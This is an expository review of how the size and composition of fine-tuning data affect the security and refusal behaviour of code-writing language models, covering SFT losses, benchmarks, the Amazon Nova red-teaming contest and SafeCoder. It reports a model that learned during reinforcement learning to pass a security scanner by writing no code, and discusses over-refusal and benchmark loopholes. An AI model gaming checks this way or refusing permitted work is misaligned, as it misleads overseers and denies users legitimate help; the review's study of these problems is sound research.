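# How the Size and Mix of Fine-Tuning Data Affect the Safety of Code-Writing Language Models

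## What does fine-tuning data teach a model that writes code?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which can be a word, part of a word or a symbol. Software produces an answer by repeatedly picking a token and adding it to the text. Developers first pretrain the model to predict the next token across a huge collection of web pages, books and source code. They then apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on a much smaller set of example requests, each paired with the answer it should give. These examples shape how a coding assistant responds both to programmers who will trust whatever code it returns and to people who want help with an attack.

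*Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (Sahai, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which five university teams built automated attackers and five others hardened a coding assistant against them, all starting from the same model of 8 billion parameters. Amazon pretrained that model on 3.5 trillion tokens of English and code, then applied only light SFT. The pretrained model solved 45.1% of the short Python problems in the HumanEval benchmark at the first attempt, and the fine-tuned one solved 78.0%. But the pretrained model already solved 74.4% when given ten attempts per problem. Much of the skill seems to have been there before SFT, which made the model more likely to succeed at the first attempt.

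Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls this view "elicitation" and shows that a purely pretrained model continues text rather than answering questions. Given the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, Llama 3.1 405B Base supplies the right name and then continues with text about governors, executive orders and a treaty on plant breeding. Lambert warns against taking the idea of elicitation too far, because a few thousand examples can change a model's manner a great deal, but the gains do not always carry over to harder abilities. This matters for code because declining a request is plausibly close to manner, while writing a secure program requires knowledge of many particular pitfalls.

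### The loss, and what it rewards

SFT adjusts the model's parameters to reduce a number called the loss. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, give its standard form, the negative log-likelihood of the answer:

$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\bigl[\log P_\theta(a_1 \mid r) + \log P_\theta(a_2 \mid r, a_1) + \dots + \log P_\theta(a_n \mid r, a_1, \dots, a_{n-1})\bigr]$$

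Here $r$ is the request, $a_1, \dots, a_n$ are the tokens of the example answer, and $\theta$ are the model's parameters. Each $P_\theta$ is the probability the model gives to a token of the answer, given the request and the answer's earlier tokens. A token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6, so the tokens the model was unlikely to write have the most effect on training. Pretraining uses the same loss on different data, but in SFT developers normally leave the request's tokens out of the sum so that the model learns to answer requests rather than write them.

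The formula rewards imitation of the answers in the data and has no term for security, correctness or harm. *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (He, Vero and colleagues, 2024) shows how small the difference between a good answer and a bad one can be. In one example, two programs that generate an encryption key differ only in the key's length, which is 2048 bits in one and 1024 in the other, too short to be safe. If the training set contains the weak version, the loss trains the model to write 1024 as strongly as it would have trained it to write 2048. Security-related changes make up about 9% of a program's tokens on average across the paper's dataset, so most of an ordinary SFT loss comes from code that has no bearing on the weakness. The paper's own method restricts the loss to the critical tokens and adds a penalty for the insecure ones. Four leading models that had been through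 ordinary instruction tuning wrote secure code only about 60% of the time, which He and colleagues attribute to too little attention to security in the tuning data.

Fine-tuned models can do more than copy their examples, however. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) likens SFT to behavioural cloning in robotics, where a machine learns a task from an expert's recorded movements. A common concern about cloning is that it fails in unfamiliar situations. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this applies to SFT, using two puzzle games, and found that models trained on varied prompts coped well with instructions they had never met. Kopiczko and colleagues trained one model on worked solutions that ended in the right answer and another on solutions that ended in a wrong one. The model trained on wrong solutions did about as well on competition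 mathematics, perhaps because wrong solutions come from harder problems. A model may therefore learn something from an example other than what its developers chose it to teach. This mathematics result does not show that insecure code is harmless as training material, but it is a reason not to guess a dataset's effect from its label.

Two other methods often follow SFT. Preference training, most commonly direct preference optimization (DPO), uses pairs of answers to the same request and makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. Reinforcement learning scores answers the model writes itself and makes high-scoring ones more likely. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) says that SFT teaches form, preference training teaches taste, and reinforcement learning with scores from a program such as a unit test teaches judgment.

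### Two ways to fail

Suppose a student asks for a function that looks up a customer by name in a database. The shortest program builds the query by joining the name a visitor typed to the text around it, which is written in SQL, the language of database queries. This works with ordinary names. But nothing in the finished query marks which part the programmer wrote, so a visitor who types SQL instead of a name can change what the query does.

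This is SQL injection. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software and hardware weakness types maintained by the non-profit MITRE, lists it as *CWE-89*, "Improper Neutralization of Special Elements used in an SQL Command". It ranks second in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025). *PurpCode* (Liu, Diwan and colleagues, 2025) counted 943 entries in the catalogue, before MITRE released version 5.0 on 28 October 2026 (*News & Events*, 2026). Researchers use CWE numbers to label both training examples and the flaws they find in a model's output.

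A better answer would give the student everything they asked for without the security hole. SEI's *IDS00-J. Prevent SQL injection*, a Java coding rule from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, provides one. Its query reads `select * from db_user where username=? and password=?`, and the program supplies the two values separately, so the database handles them as data and never as commands.

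Now suppose another user asks for a program that secretly records everything their partner types on a shared laptop. The model should decline, because code with no CWE weaknesses would only do the harm more reliably.

Young and Moody (2026) reviewed thirteen collections of malicious coding requests in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*. They criticize the literature on "code security" for routinely conflating two problems, writing vulnerable code and helping with malicious aims, though these involve different requests, labels and threats. In the Nova contest, an attacker won a conversation if the assistant either produced vulnerable Python code or helped with a malicious aim.

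Some requests fall between the two. Liu and colleagues, whose team won the defenders' side of the contest, describe a user who wants a program that sends an email and insists that it leave out security measures. In their example answer, the model declines. An assistant could also write the program with the security measures included and explain why, and the team's guidelines allow the model to help with the safe part of a request if there is one.

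### Why the data can pull in opposite directions

Developers who want to reduce both failures without making the model useless draw on three kinds of examples.

| Kind of data | Request | Answer in the example | Risk if it dominates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure-code data | An ordinary coding task, such as the customer lookup | Working code free of known weaknesses | Well-made code for malicious users too |
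| Refusal data | A malicious task, such as the hidden recorder | A refusal | Over-refusal |
| Utility data | Ordinary coding tasks and questions, with no safety purpose | A correct and helpful answer | Both failures persist |

Over-refusal means declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. A network administrator who wants to block an attack asks how it works in much the same words as an attacker would.

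Secure-code examples and refusal examples conflict most visibly in how an answer begins. When a request involves passwords or network connections, each secure-code example makes the model more likely to start its reply with code, while each refusal example makes it more likely to start with an apology. Both kinds of example adjust the same parameters, so unless they also show how the two users differ, improving the model's replies to one can worsen its replies to the other.

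Liu and colleagues saw an extreme version of this problem during reinforcement learning. They rewarded answers in which a static analyser, a program that inspects code without running it, found no weakness, and the model learned to pass by writing no code. They then gave full reward on secure-coding tasks only to answers that contained secure code, while a refusal earned 0.8. Amazon had anticipated the same trick in the contest and sharply cut a defender's score if its assistant became less useful than the original model.

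Models can also fail to extend refusals from prose to code, even where developers would expect them to. Young and Moody report on a companion test in which thirteen models specialised in code refused nearly all requests for harmful information in prose. The models refused matched requests for working code on the same topics less often, by 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points depending on the model. Refusal data made up of questions and explanations may therefore do little to make a model refuse harmful requests for code.

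A single-turn request puts everything in one message, but in a multi-turn conversation the harmful aim may emerge gradually or be spread across steps that each look innocent. The Nova contest allowed up to five messages from the attacker and five replies. When developers fine-tune on conversations, they also have to choose which replies to include in the loss. Lambert describes two common options, counting only the assistant's last reply or counting all of its replies. If a conversation ends in a refusal, counting only the last reply teaches the model to refuse at that point, while counting all of them also teaches it to give the helpful answers that led up to the refusal.

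### Size is not one quantity, and composition is not size

The question of whether more safety data makes a model safer is ambiguous, because "more" can refer to the number of examples, the number of tokens in them, or the number of training passes over them. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained models on 5,000 examples from each of four commercial datasets, yet the number of answer tokens per example differed by a factor of 18 to 23 between datasets. Safety data has a similar gap in length between a one-line refusal and a hundred-line program, which affects how much each contributes to the loss.

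Lagasse, Kierans and colleagues (2025), in *A Scaling Law for Token Efficiency in LLM Fine-Tuning*, argue that total tokens are a poor measure of size, and propose the law

$$\text{Accuracy} = A\,V^{\beta} M^{\gamma} + E, \qquad V = N \cdot L,$$

where $N$ is the number of examples, $L$ their average length in tokens and $M$ the size of the model; $A$, $\beta$, $\gamma$ and $E$ are fitted constants. The argument is sound but the formula does not quite deliver it. $N$ times $L$ simply is the total number of tokens, so a thousand answers of a hundred tokens and a hundred answers of a thousand tokens get the same prediction. A study needs to report $N$ and $L$ separately.

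Researchers disagree most about the effect of repeated passes over the data. O'Neill and colleagues compared repeated training on 5,000 examples with training on 10,000 fresh ones, keeping the total number of example-passes equal. Fresh examples gave a lower loss on held-out data in all twelve comparisons, by 16% on average. Kopiczko and colleagues found a seemingly opposite result. With the number of parameter updates fixed, a model trained for 128 passes over 400 long reasoning examples beat one trained for a single pass over 51,200, by 12 to 26 percentage points on mathematics and science tests. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the first comparison is of held-out loss and the second is of test scores. In both studies, repetition made held-out loss worse while performance on the task held up or improved. Part of the gain in the reasoning study also came from models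 learning to finish their answers. They finished only 24% after one pass, but 89% after 32. The studies do disagree about side effects. O'Neill and colleagues saw general instruction-following decline with extra passes, while Kopiczko and colleagues saw no more forgetting than a single pass over a large dataset causes.

Composition covers the kinds of examples in the data, the proportion of each kind, where the examples come from, how varied they are, and how many turns they have. It can change while the size of the dataset stays fixed. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) studies how to choose the best mixture for a given amount of data.

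When a study changes the size and the mix of its fine-tuning data at the same time, even careful measurement of the resulting models can't show which change made the difference. Suppose a team fine-tunes a model on 10,000 examples, of which 1,000 (10%) are refusals. Later it trains again on 20,000, of which 5,000 (25%) are refusals, and the new model helps fewer malicious users. The cause could be the larger dataset, the larger share of refusals, or the extra updates in a longer run. The team could separate size from mix with two more runs, one with 20,000 examples and 10% refusals, which changes only the size, and one with 10,000 examples and 25% refusals, which changes only the mix. Statisticians call this grid of four runs a factorial design. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) uses one for pretraining data, with nine mixtures that vary the source of the web text and the proportion of code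 independently.

*How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning* (Dong, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to separate the effects of the amount of fine-tuning data from those of its proportions. Dong and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA models on mathematics, code and general conversation, separately and together, at five dataset sizes from the full set down to 1/256 of it. Mixing the three helped when data was scarce and hurt when it was plentiful. They then held one body of data fixed, varied the amount of another, and concluded that amounts matter more than ratios. Because this design changes the total along with the ratio, either could have caused a change in score, though a flat score, as in mathematics, is still informative. Scores changed mostly in coding, and Dong and colleagues suspect this is because the conversation data also contained code.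 None of their data concerned safety. But if overlap between kinds of data also makes proportions matter in safety training, the ratio of secure-code data to refusal data should matter a good deal, since the requests in both use much of the same vocabulary.

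## How are safety and usefulness measured?

Researchers measure how often a coding model writes insecure code, how often it helps malicious users, and how much ordinary work it still does after a change in its training data. They use code scanners, tests that run the code, other language models and human experts. All of these are sometimes wrong, so a small difference between two models can come from measurement error rather than the training data.

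### Finding weaknesses in code

A static analyser checks a program's code against a set of rules. Some rules match suspicious patterns, such as a password written into the code, and others trace data through the program. In the customer-lookup example, the name a visitor types is a "source" of untrusted data, and the database call is a "sink", where such data can do damage. If the analyser finds a path from source to sink with no safeguard along it, it reports a possible SQL injection.

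Static analysis takes few resources and gives the same result every time, but an analyser may raise a false alarm because it doesn't recognise an unusual safeguard, or miss a weakness because it has no rule for it. Lian, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *A.S.E* that general-purpose analysers often make both errors when they haven't been adapted to the language and project. For their benchmark, they collected more than 100,000 vulnerability records and filtered them down to about 50,000 candidate code repositories. They then ran the analysers CodeQL and Joern and kept only the cases where an alert fell on lines that developers had changed to fix the flaw. This left 199 cases, from which security experts still had to remove obvious false alarms. These numbers don't give an error rate, because a correct alert can fall on a different line from the fix, but they are a reason not to treat a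 clean scan as proof of security.

A vulnerability rate also depends on what the analyser's makers count as a weakness. Sahai and colleagues list the weaknesses that Amazon CodeGuru, the analyser used in the Nova contest, found most often in the third tournament. Resource leaks, where a program fails to release something such as an open file, came first with 1,221 findings. Operating-system command injection was second with 1,180, and missing connection timeouts were fifth with 254. SQL injection was not in the top ten. A team could therefore have noticeably improved its score by training its model to close files.

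The contestants could also run CodeGuru themselves, and many used it to collect data. A model trained on code that passes CodeGuru's checks may learn to avoid the flaws CodeGuru detects but still reproduce those it misses. A fall in CodeGuru findings is then weaker evidence of security than a fall in findings from a tool the developers had not used.

Tests that run the code avoid some of these problems. *CWEval*, as *MACGen* (2026) describes it, has functional tests for each task and security tests that try to trigger a particular CWE weakness. In *BaxBench*, models write complete backend applications, the parts of websites that run on the server. For the customer lookup, a functional test would search for a known customer, and a security test would submit a name containing SQL and check what the database did. A successful attack shows that the weakness is real, but a program that passes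 may still be vulnerable to attacks that the test's author didn't think of. Lian and colleagues argue that *BaxBench* under-reports vulnerabilities because its tests have to suit any language and framework.

Benchmarks can differ in what they count as "secure". *SEEK* (2026) uses both CodeGuard+, which combines unit tests with CodeQL checks, and CyberSecEval, which applies static rules and reports the share of outputs with no insecure practice. A program that does nothing useful can pass CyberSecEval. Scores from the two benchmarks are not directly comparable.

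### Deciding whether a model helped an attacker

A scan for weaknesses can't show whether a model should have written the code at all. Human experts can judge this, but they are slow and expensive, and they need rules for unclear cases. The annotators in the Nova contest looked for requests that were either openly malicious or "malicious in most contexts". Their guidelines treat a program that logs keystrokes to a file as harmless, but one that does so without the user's knowledge as malicious. Under these guidelines, a request isn't benign just because it is for security testing or education. The contest's attackers were all bots, but with real users, the same rule would classify some professionals as malicious for doing their jobs.

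Sahai and colleagues had annotators judge the intent of each request, because they considered working out what every program did too tedious and error-prone. Any Python code the assistant gave in reply to a request judged malicious counted as a loss, even if the code was harmless. This rule penalises an assistant that helps only with the safe part of a request, and it ignores malicious programs in other languages.

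A simpler method is to search replies to malicious requests for Python code blocks and count any reply that contains one as compliance. This would match the contest's rule on code quite closely, especially because Amazon had filtered the original model's fine-tuning data so that the model put code only inside marked blocks. Outside the contest, the method is less accurate because it counts harmless demonstrations as help with an attack and misses detailed instructions in prose and programs in other languages. If training changes the format of a model's replies, the measured malicious compliance rate can fall while the model remains just as helpful to attackers.

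A language model can also act as the judge, since it can recognise harmful prose and partial help and grade thousands of replies. But Lian and colleagues warn that its verdicts are sensitive to the wording of its instructions, the model version and the randomness in its output. Using one judge for every model in a study makes the comparison fairer, but the judge may still favour a style of answer that one of the training sets encourages. Comparing a sample of its verdicts with those of human experts would show how large the problem is.

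### Why a model that writes no code looks secure

Suppose three models receive the same 100 harmless coding requests. The first writes a program for every request, the second refuses them all, and the third attempts the 20 easiest and refuses the rest.

| Model | Working programs | Replies with no weakness | Working and secure | Secure share of working programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always writes code | 80 | 60 | 48 | 60% |
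| Always refuses | 0 | 100 | 0 | Undefined |
| Attempts 20 tasks | 20 | 98 | 18 | 90% |

The model that always refuses has a vulnerability rate of zero because it writes no code that could contain a weakness. An empty program would also score zero. If researchers count only the replies that both work and are secure, the order reverses, and the model that always writes code comes first with 48.

The last column doesn't solve the problem because it rewards the third model for avoiding hard tasks. *SoK* (2026), a review of secure code generation, found this kind of problem in practice. One method, applied while the model answers rather than during training, achieved the highest share of secure programs among working ones, often by breaking programs that had worked before. The number of programs that were both correct and secure did not change significantly.

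Researchers often have a model write several programs for each task. If it writes $n$ programs and $s$ of them are both correct and secure, the joint score for $k$ attempts is

$$\text{secure-pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-s}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

averaged over all tasks. The fraction is the probability that $k$ programs drawn at random from the $n$ include no good one. With ten programs, three of them good, the score is 30% for one attempt and about 92% for five. The five-attempt score is relevant only if someone can pick out the good program. A user who runs the first answer needs the score for one attempt.

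The joint score can still hide a trade-off between safety and usefulness. A model that writes 60 working programs, 48 of them secure, gets the same joint score as the first model in the table but completes 20 fewer tasks. Researchers therefore also need to report the share of programs that work. The joint score also doesn't apply to malicious requests, which a model should refuse. Researchers need to test these separately, along with harmless requests that resemble them, to detect over-refusal.

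### Results for recent models

Even strong coding agents have low scores when security counts. An agent here is a model together with a "harness", the software that lets it edit files and run commands. Endor Labs' *Agent Security League*, a benchmark run by a company that sells software-security tools, reports these results from spring 2026:

| Harness and model | Date tested | Functional | Secure |
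|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | 25 April 2026 | 84.9% | 24.0% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 25 April 2026 | 62.6% | 22.4% |
| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.8 | 30 May 2026 | 75.4% | 20.7% |
| Cursor, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 20 May 2026 | 79.3% | 17.9% |

A joint score for correctness and security can't be higher than either score alone, so GPT-5.5 in Cursor produced code that was both correct and secure on at most 24.0% of tasks. On at least 60.9% of tasks, its code worked but failed the security standard. In the Codex harness, the same model scored 22.3 percentage points lower on functional correctness than in Cursor, but only 1.6 points lower on security. Studies of training data therefore have to keep the harness fixed, or they may attribute a change caused by the harness to the data.

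*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) covers newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and uses the joint score as its main result. It has 450 tasks, made up of 150 scenarios at three sizes that differ in how much of the project the model must write. Each model gets one attempt per task. The benchmark also counts how many scenarios a model passes at all three sizes. This count is relevant to training data because a model might learn to avoid a weakness in a short function but reintroduce it when it has to write the surrounding application.

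*A.S.E* also tests models on whole repositories, though its 26 models date from 2025 or earlier. Lian and colleagues took 40 real web projects with known vulnerabilities and made 80 variants by renaming or rearranging code, so that models could not rely on memory. They removed the vulnerable part of each project and asked the model to fill the gap using the rest of the file and other relevant files. The tasks cover SQL injection, cross-site scripting, path traversal and command injection. Experts wrote analyser rules for each project's known flaw. These rules should be more accurate than general ones, but they do not cover other flaws the model might add.

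The overall score is 60% security, 30% quality and 10% stability, meaning consistency across three runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first with 63.01, scoring 46.72 for security, 91.58 for quality and 75.00 for stability. OpenAI's o3 came last with 10.22, scoring 0.36 for both security and quality but 98.91 for stability. Because the overall score is a weighted sum, o3 received almost all its points for failing consistently, which would not happen with a joint score.

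In *A.S.E*, a patch passes for "quality" if it applies cleanly to the repository and satisfies basic checks such as correct syntax. Whether the feature works is not tested. The security point requires only that the number of alerts falls, so a harmless function that does nothing could apparently get full marks for both. The benchmark uses realistic projects but still has the loophole shown in the worked example.

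### The Amazon Nova AI Challenge in 2025

The Nova contest combined several of these methods. Amazon gave its model to the five defending teams, while the five attacking teams could only send messages to the finished assistants. In each tournament, every attacking team held 200 conversations with each assistant, so each assistant faced 1,000. Conversations were limited to five prompts. From the second tournament on, attackers also had 200 unscored conversations with each assistant to look for weak points.

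Besides fine-tuning the model, the defenders could change its standing instructions, screen incoming messages and repair its output, using extra models of up to 800 million parameters in total under the rules. The scores therefore measure whole systems, and alone can't show what a team's training data contributed.

Amazon first ran CodeGuru on the Python code in the assistant's replies. The defender lost the conversation if CodeGuru reported any finding of medium severity or above. Otherwise, three cybersecurity experts labelled the conversation for malicious compliance, and the majority decided. In the third tournament, defenders lost 1,039 of the 5,000 conversations for vulnerable code and 178 for malicious compliance. Sahai and colleagues conclude that vulnerable code was harder to prevent, because the difference between a secure program and an insecure one can be subtle. But part of the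 gap may come from the procedure, because a conversation with both failures never reached the experts and counted only as vulnerable code.

The defence success rate was the share of conversations the defender did not lose, but technical failures also lowered it. One team in the third tournament had 119 conversations fail for technical reasons and a rate of 75%. Without those failures, its rate would have been about 85%, almost the same as the winner's.

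To stop teams from winning by refusing everything, Amazon also measured utility on several sets of harmless requests. One set contained general questions about cybersecurity, and a language-model judge checked whether the assistant avoided answering them. Another contained requests for short functions, which were tested to see whether they worked. A third contained more realistic tasks, such as database access, and a language model graded the responses. Some conversations in this third set opened with malicious messages and then turned to a harmless request, to catch assistants that kept refusing. Attackers contributed further examples. After the second tournament, Amazon began to disguise harmless coding problems using the attackers' techniques, so that a defender that had learned to refuse any request disguised this way would lose utility.

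Amazon expressed each utility result as a percentage of the original model's, capped it at 100 and averaged the sets. The defender's score was

$$\text{score} = \text{defence success rate} \times \left(\frac{\text{utility}}{100}\right)^4.$$

Because the score depends on the fourth power of utility, a drop in utility from 100 to 95 lowers the score by about 19%. In the first tournament, one team had a defence success rate of 75.10% and a utility of 91.91, which gave it a score of 53.58. Another team defended 87.10% of its conversations, but its utility of 74.66 reduced its score to 27.06. It finished behind a third team that had defended only 50.30% with no loss of utility. If Amazon had simply multiplied the two numbers, the second team would have scored 65.0 and finished ahead of the third. The ranking therefore reflects Amazon's view of how much usefulness a defender may give up, as well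 as how safe the assistants were.

Amazon made a similar adjustment for attackers. It multiplied their success rate by a measure of how much their successful conversations differed in wording, so that those who repeated one trick scored lower.

Scores from different tournaments are hard to compare because both the attackers and the defenders kept changing. Defenders trained on attacks from earlier rounds, and the teams that had lost the most had the most examples of successful attacks to learn from. Sahai and colleagues believe this caused the large swings in the rankings. A team's score may have risen because it had learned to resist earlier attacks or because it faced weaker ones.

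Four teams on each side reached the finals. After another automated tournament, eight experts worked in pairs to attack the assistants by hand and judge their usefulness. The experts chose the winners after seeing the automated scores. Amazon's *Pushing the boundaries of secure AI* names PurpCorn-PLAN, from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, as the winning defender and AlquistCoder, from the Czech Technical University in Prague, as runner-up. PurCL, from Purdue University, was the winning attacker.

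### The 2026 edition

The second contest moved from short conversations about code to agents that work on software projects. CIIRC CTU, the Czech Technical University institute behind AlquistCoder, describes agents that plan, write and verify changes in several steps. *IST, engineering students competing in global Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (Fetzer, 2026) reports that there were again five defending and five attacking teams. The teams now had access to Nova Forge, an Amazon service that supplies versions of the company's models from different stages of training. Defenders could add their own data before the final fine-tuning, which makes the effect of SFT data harder to isolate.

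Under Amazon's 2026 rules, each tournament had two phases. In the first, coding assistants extended complete web applications over several turns at the request of simulated users. The attacking teams built the benign users, while the defending teams built malicious ones to use against their rivals. Automated tests checked whether the requested features worked. In the second phase, the attackers' bots searched the finished applications for vulnerabilities and tried to exploit them. Amazon scored the results with automated tests and human reviewers.

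This comes closer to the joint score, since the same application has to work and withstand attack. A successful exploit is also better evidence of a weakness than an analyser's alert. But a defender's result still depends on its opponents, because an application that no bot breaks may only have been attacked by weak bots. Human judges decided the final ranking on ease of use, the quality of the solution and its resistance to attack. Amazon planned to announce the winners in October 2026, but no announcement seems to have appeared by early December.

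## Do more secure-code examples mean fewer vulnerabilities?

Adding secure-code examples seems to help most when they cover weaknesses missing from the training data. More examples of weaknesses the data already covers bring smaller, less reliable gains. Most of the evidence comes from models with one to seven billion parameters, and few experiments vary only the number of examples.

### SafeCoder

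In 2024 He and colleagues introduced SafeCoder, a training method that uses pairs of programs, one with a known weakness and the other the same program after a developer fixed it. They started with more than 145 million commits (recorded changes to code) from public GitHub projects and kept about 150,000 that matched a keyword search of the commit messages and changed at most 40 lines and two files. They managed to run the code analyzer CodeQL on 25,000 repositories, and in 4.9% of cases it reported a weakness before the change and none after it. After thinning out two over-represented weakness types and removing errors, they had 465 pairs covering 23 CWE types in six groups of programming languages. For each pair, GPT-4 wrote a short request that described the program's purpose without mentioning security.

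The dataset also includes 803 pairs that He and colleagues took from an earlier method, SVEN, which covered nine weakness types in two languages. In total, it has 1,268 pairs and 25 weakness types. The researchers trained on 90% of the pairs and kept the rest for validation.

SafeCoder finds the security-relevant tokens by comparing the two programs in a pair, and applies two losses to them:

$$L_{\text{sec}} = -\sum_t m_t \log P_\theta(s_t \mid r, s_{<t}), \qquad L_{\text{vul}} = -\sum_t m'_t \log\bigl(1 - P_\theta(v_t \mid r, v_{<t})\bigr)$$

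Here $r$ is the request, $s_t$ is a token of the fixed program, $v_t$ is a token of the vulnerable one, and $s_{<t}$ and $v_{<t}$ are the tokens before them. The masks $m_t$ and $m'_t$ are 1 where the programs differ and 0 elsewhere. The first loss makes the secure tokens more likely, and the second makes the insecure ones less likely. In the earlier encryption-key example, only the key length counts toward the losses. If the model gives 1024 a probability of 0.9, that token adds about 2.3 to the second loss, compared with about 0.1 at a probability of 0.1.

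SafeCoder mixes these pairs with ordinary instruction data in a single training run. At each step, it draws an example at random and applies the standard loss if the example is ordinary, or the sum of the two losses above if it is a security pair. The ordinary data consists of 33,000 coding examples for models specialised in code and 18,000 real conversations for general models. The paper reports that the ordinary data is 12 or 5 times the size of the security data. The raw counts give a much higher ratio, so these figures presumably include the repeated copies of security pairs described below.

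He and colleagues tested six models on 60 short coding tasks, each designed to elicit a specific security weakness. Each model wrote 100 programs per task. The researchers discarded programs that did not parse or compile and checked the rest with CodeQL. The table compares ordinary instruction tuning with and without SafeCoder. The HumanEval scores are for the first attempt.

| Model | Secure, without | Secure, with | HumanEval, without | HumanEval, with |
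|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-1B | 62.9% | 92.1% | 20.4% | 19.4% |
| StarCoder-3B | 68.3% | 93.0% | 30.7% | 28.0% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 66.6% | 91.2% | 36.8% | 35.9% |
| Phi-2-2.7B | 69.9% | 90.9% | 48.3% | 46.1% |
| Llama2-7B | 59.2% | 89.2% | 13.3% | 11.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 63.1% | 89.6% | 35.2% | 33.7% |

The average vulnerability rate fell from 35% to 9%. He et al. call this "security-for-free", which is nearly right, although HumanEval scores fell slightly for all six models, by less than three percentage points each. On MBPP, another set of short Python problems, four models' scores hardly changed, CodeLlama's fell by 2.7 points and Phi-2's rose by 5.6.

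These are large gains for so little data, but the test was favourable. CodeQL both verified the collected training pairs and graded the results. He and colleagues also made sure that the tasks included every combination of weakness and language in those pairs. The 9% is therefore a vulnerability rate for weaknesses the models had been trained to avoid.

### What the new pairs added

To find out how much the 465 new pairs contributed, He and colleagues trained two models without them. StarCoder-1B's secure share dropped from 92.1% to 74.1%, and Phi-2's from 90.9% to 69.2%. Phi-2 had scored 69.9% with no security data at all, so the 803 older pairs alone did not improve its average, while adding 465 pairs with broader coverage raised it by almost 22 points. This is good evidence that coverage can matter more than the number of examples, but it probably exaggerates the difference because 42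 of the 60 tasks were written to match the new pairs. The older pairs would have looked more effective on a test limited to the nine older weakness types.

The design of the loss function also affected security. When He and colleagues trained on every token of the pairs, security fell by 12.2 points for StarCoder-1B and 10.6 for Phi-2. Leaving out the penalty on insecure tokens lowered it by 5.1 and 11.9 points, respectively. All these runs used the same number of examples, so we can't predict a dataset's effect from its size alone.

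The new data was also uneven. It had 76 pairs for cross-site scripting and 67 for SQL injection, but only one for CWE-732, which concerns files with the wrong access permissions. He and colleagues corrected for this by upsampling. They treated each combination of weakness and language as a class and repeated random examples from small classes until each class had at least $k$ examples. For StarCoder-1B, they tried several values of $k$ with five training runs each. Upsampling raised the average secure share and made the runs more consistent, but increasing $k$ beyond 20 helped little. They set $k$ to 20 for the code models and 40 for the general ones. Upsampling adds no new information, so the gain must come from giving rare weaknesses more weight, from the additional training updates, or from both.

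On individual tasks, the number of new examples poorly predicts the gain. When He and colleagues added the new pairs to StarCoder-1B's training, its secure share on one file-permission task rose from 29.5% to 81.4%, even though the pairs included only one example of that weakness. On a Go database task, the secure share fell from 100% to 5%, although the pairs included eight examples of SQL injection in Go. On a Python password-hashing task, it fell from 93% to 3%, despite 23 new Python examples of the same weakness. These figures come from a single model, and another training run might give different ones. But an average of 92% can still include tasks on which more data made the model much worse.

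### Varying the number of commits

Li, Rabbi and colleagues (2024), in *An Exploratory Study on Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Secure Code Generation*, tested the effect of size more directly. They collected 4,900 commits that fixed known vulnerabilities in 580 C and C++ projects, and fine-tuned CodeGen2-7B and CodeLlama-7B on the corrected code. They used two methods, LoRA and IA3, that train a small number of added parameters and leave the rest unchanged.

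Li and colleagues first fine-tuned the models on all 4,900 commits, which covered many weakness types. The models then completed 26 tasks in each language, 30 times per task. Of the programs that compiled, the researchers reported the share in which CodeQL found no vulnerability. Training on whole files with LoRA raised this share by at most 2.8 points. They then split the same commits into functions, blocks or single lines. The best of these versions raised the share by 6.4 points for CodeGen2 in C, from 56.0% to 62.4%, and by 5.4 points for CodeLlama in C++, from 59.7% to 65.1%.

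Splitting the commits into smaller pieces increased the number of training items from 14,622 files to 32,244 functions, 79,464 blocks or 1,240,407 lines. With LoRA, the models trained on single lines did worse than those trained on blocks in all four comparisons. A dataset can therefore have many times more items without containing more fixes or producing a more secure model.

CodeLlama's gain in C++ also disappears if invalid programs are counted. After training, only 67.6% of its C++ programs compiled, down from 82.4%. Its secure programs fell from 384 to 343 out of 780, even though the secure share of valid programs rose. By the same count, CodeGen2 still improved in C, from 403 secure programs to 444. Li and colleagues report no loss of ability to write correct code, but this is doubtful for CodeGen2, which solved 9.93% of a set of C++ problems before training and as few as 6.16% afterwards.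 They tested for significance on each problem separately, with only ten attempts per problem, which would miss most real differences.

In the second experiment, Li and colleagues varied the number of commits. They restricted the experiment to CWE-119, a group of errors in which a program reads or writes outside the memory set aside for it. They built up the training set by adding 100 commits at a time from 507 suitable ones. Each fine-tuned model wrote 90 programs per language, 30 for each of three tasks. The table shows what share of the valid programs were secure.

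| Model, method and language | 100 commits | 507 commits | Highest share (commits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen2, LoRA, C | 62.5% | 79.2% | 83.3% (500) |
| CodeGen2, LoRA, C++ | 81.2% | 62.5% | 81.2% (100) |
| CodeGen2, IA3, C | 65.4% | 70.1% | 70.1% (507) |
| CodeGen2, IA3, C++ | 62.0% | 65.3% | 75.0% (500) |
| CodeLlama, LoRA, C | 77.5% | 73.6% | 83.8% (200) |
| CodeLlama, LoRA, C++ | 75.0% | 83.6% | 87.1% (400) |
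| CodeLlama, IA3, C | 60.8% | 67.1% | 76.9% (400) |
| CodeLlama, IA3, C++ | 76.7% | 67.9% | 76.7% (100) |

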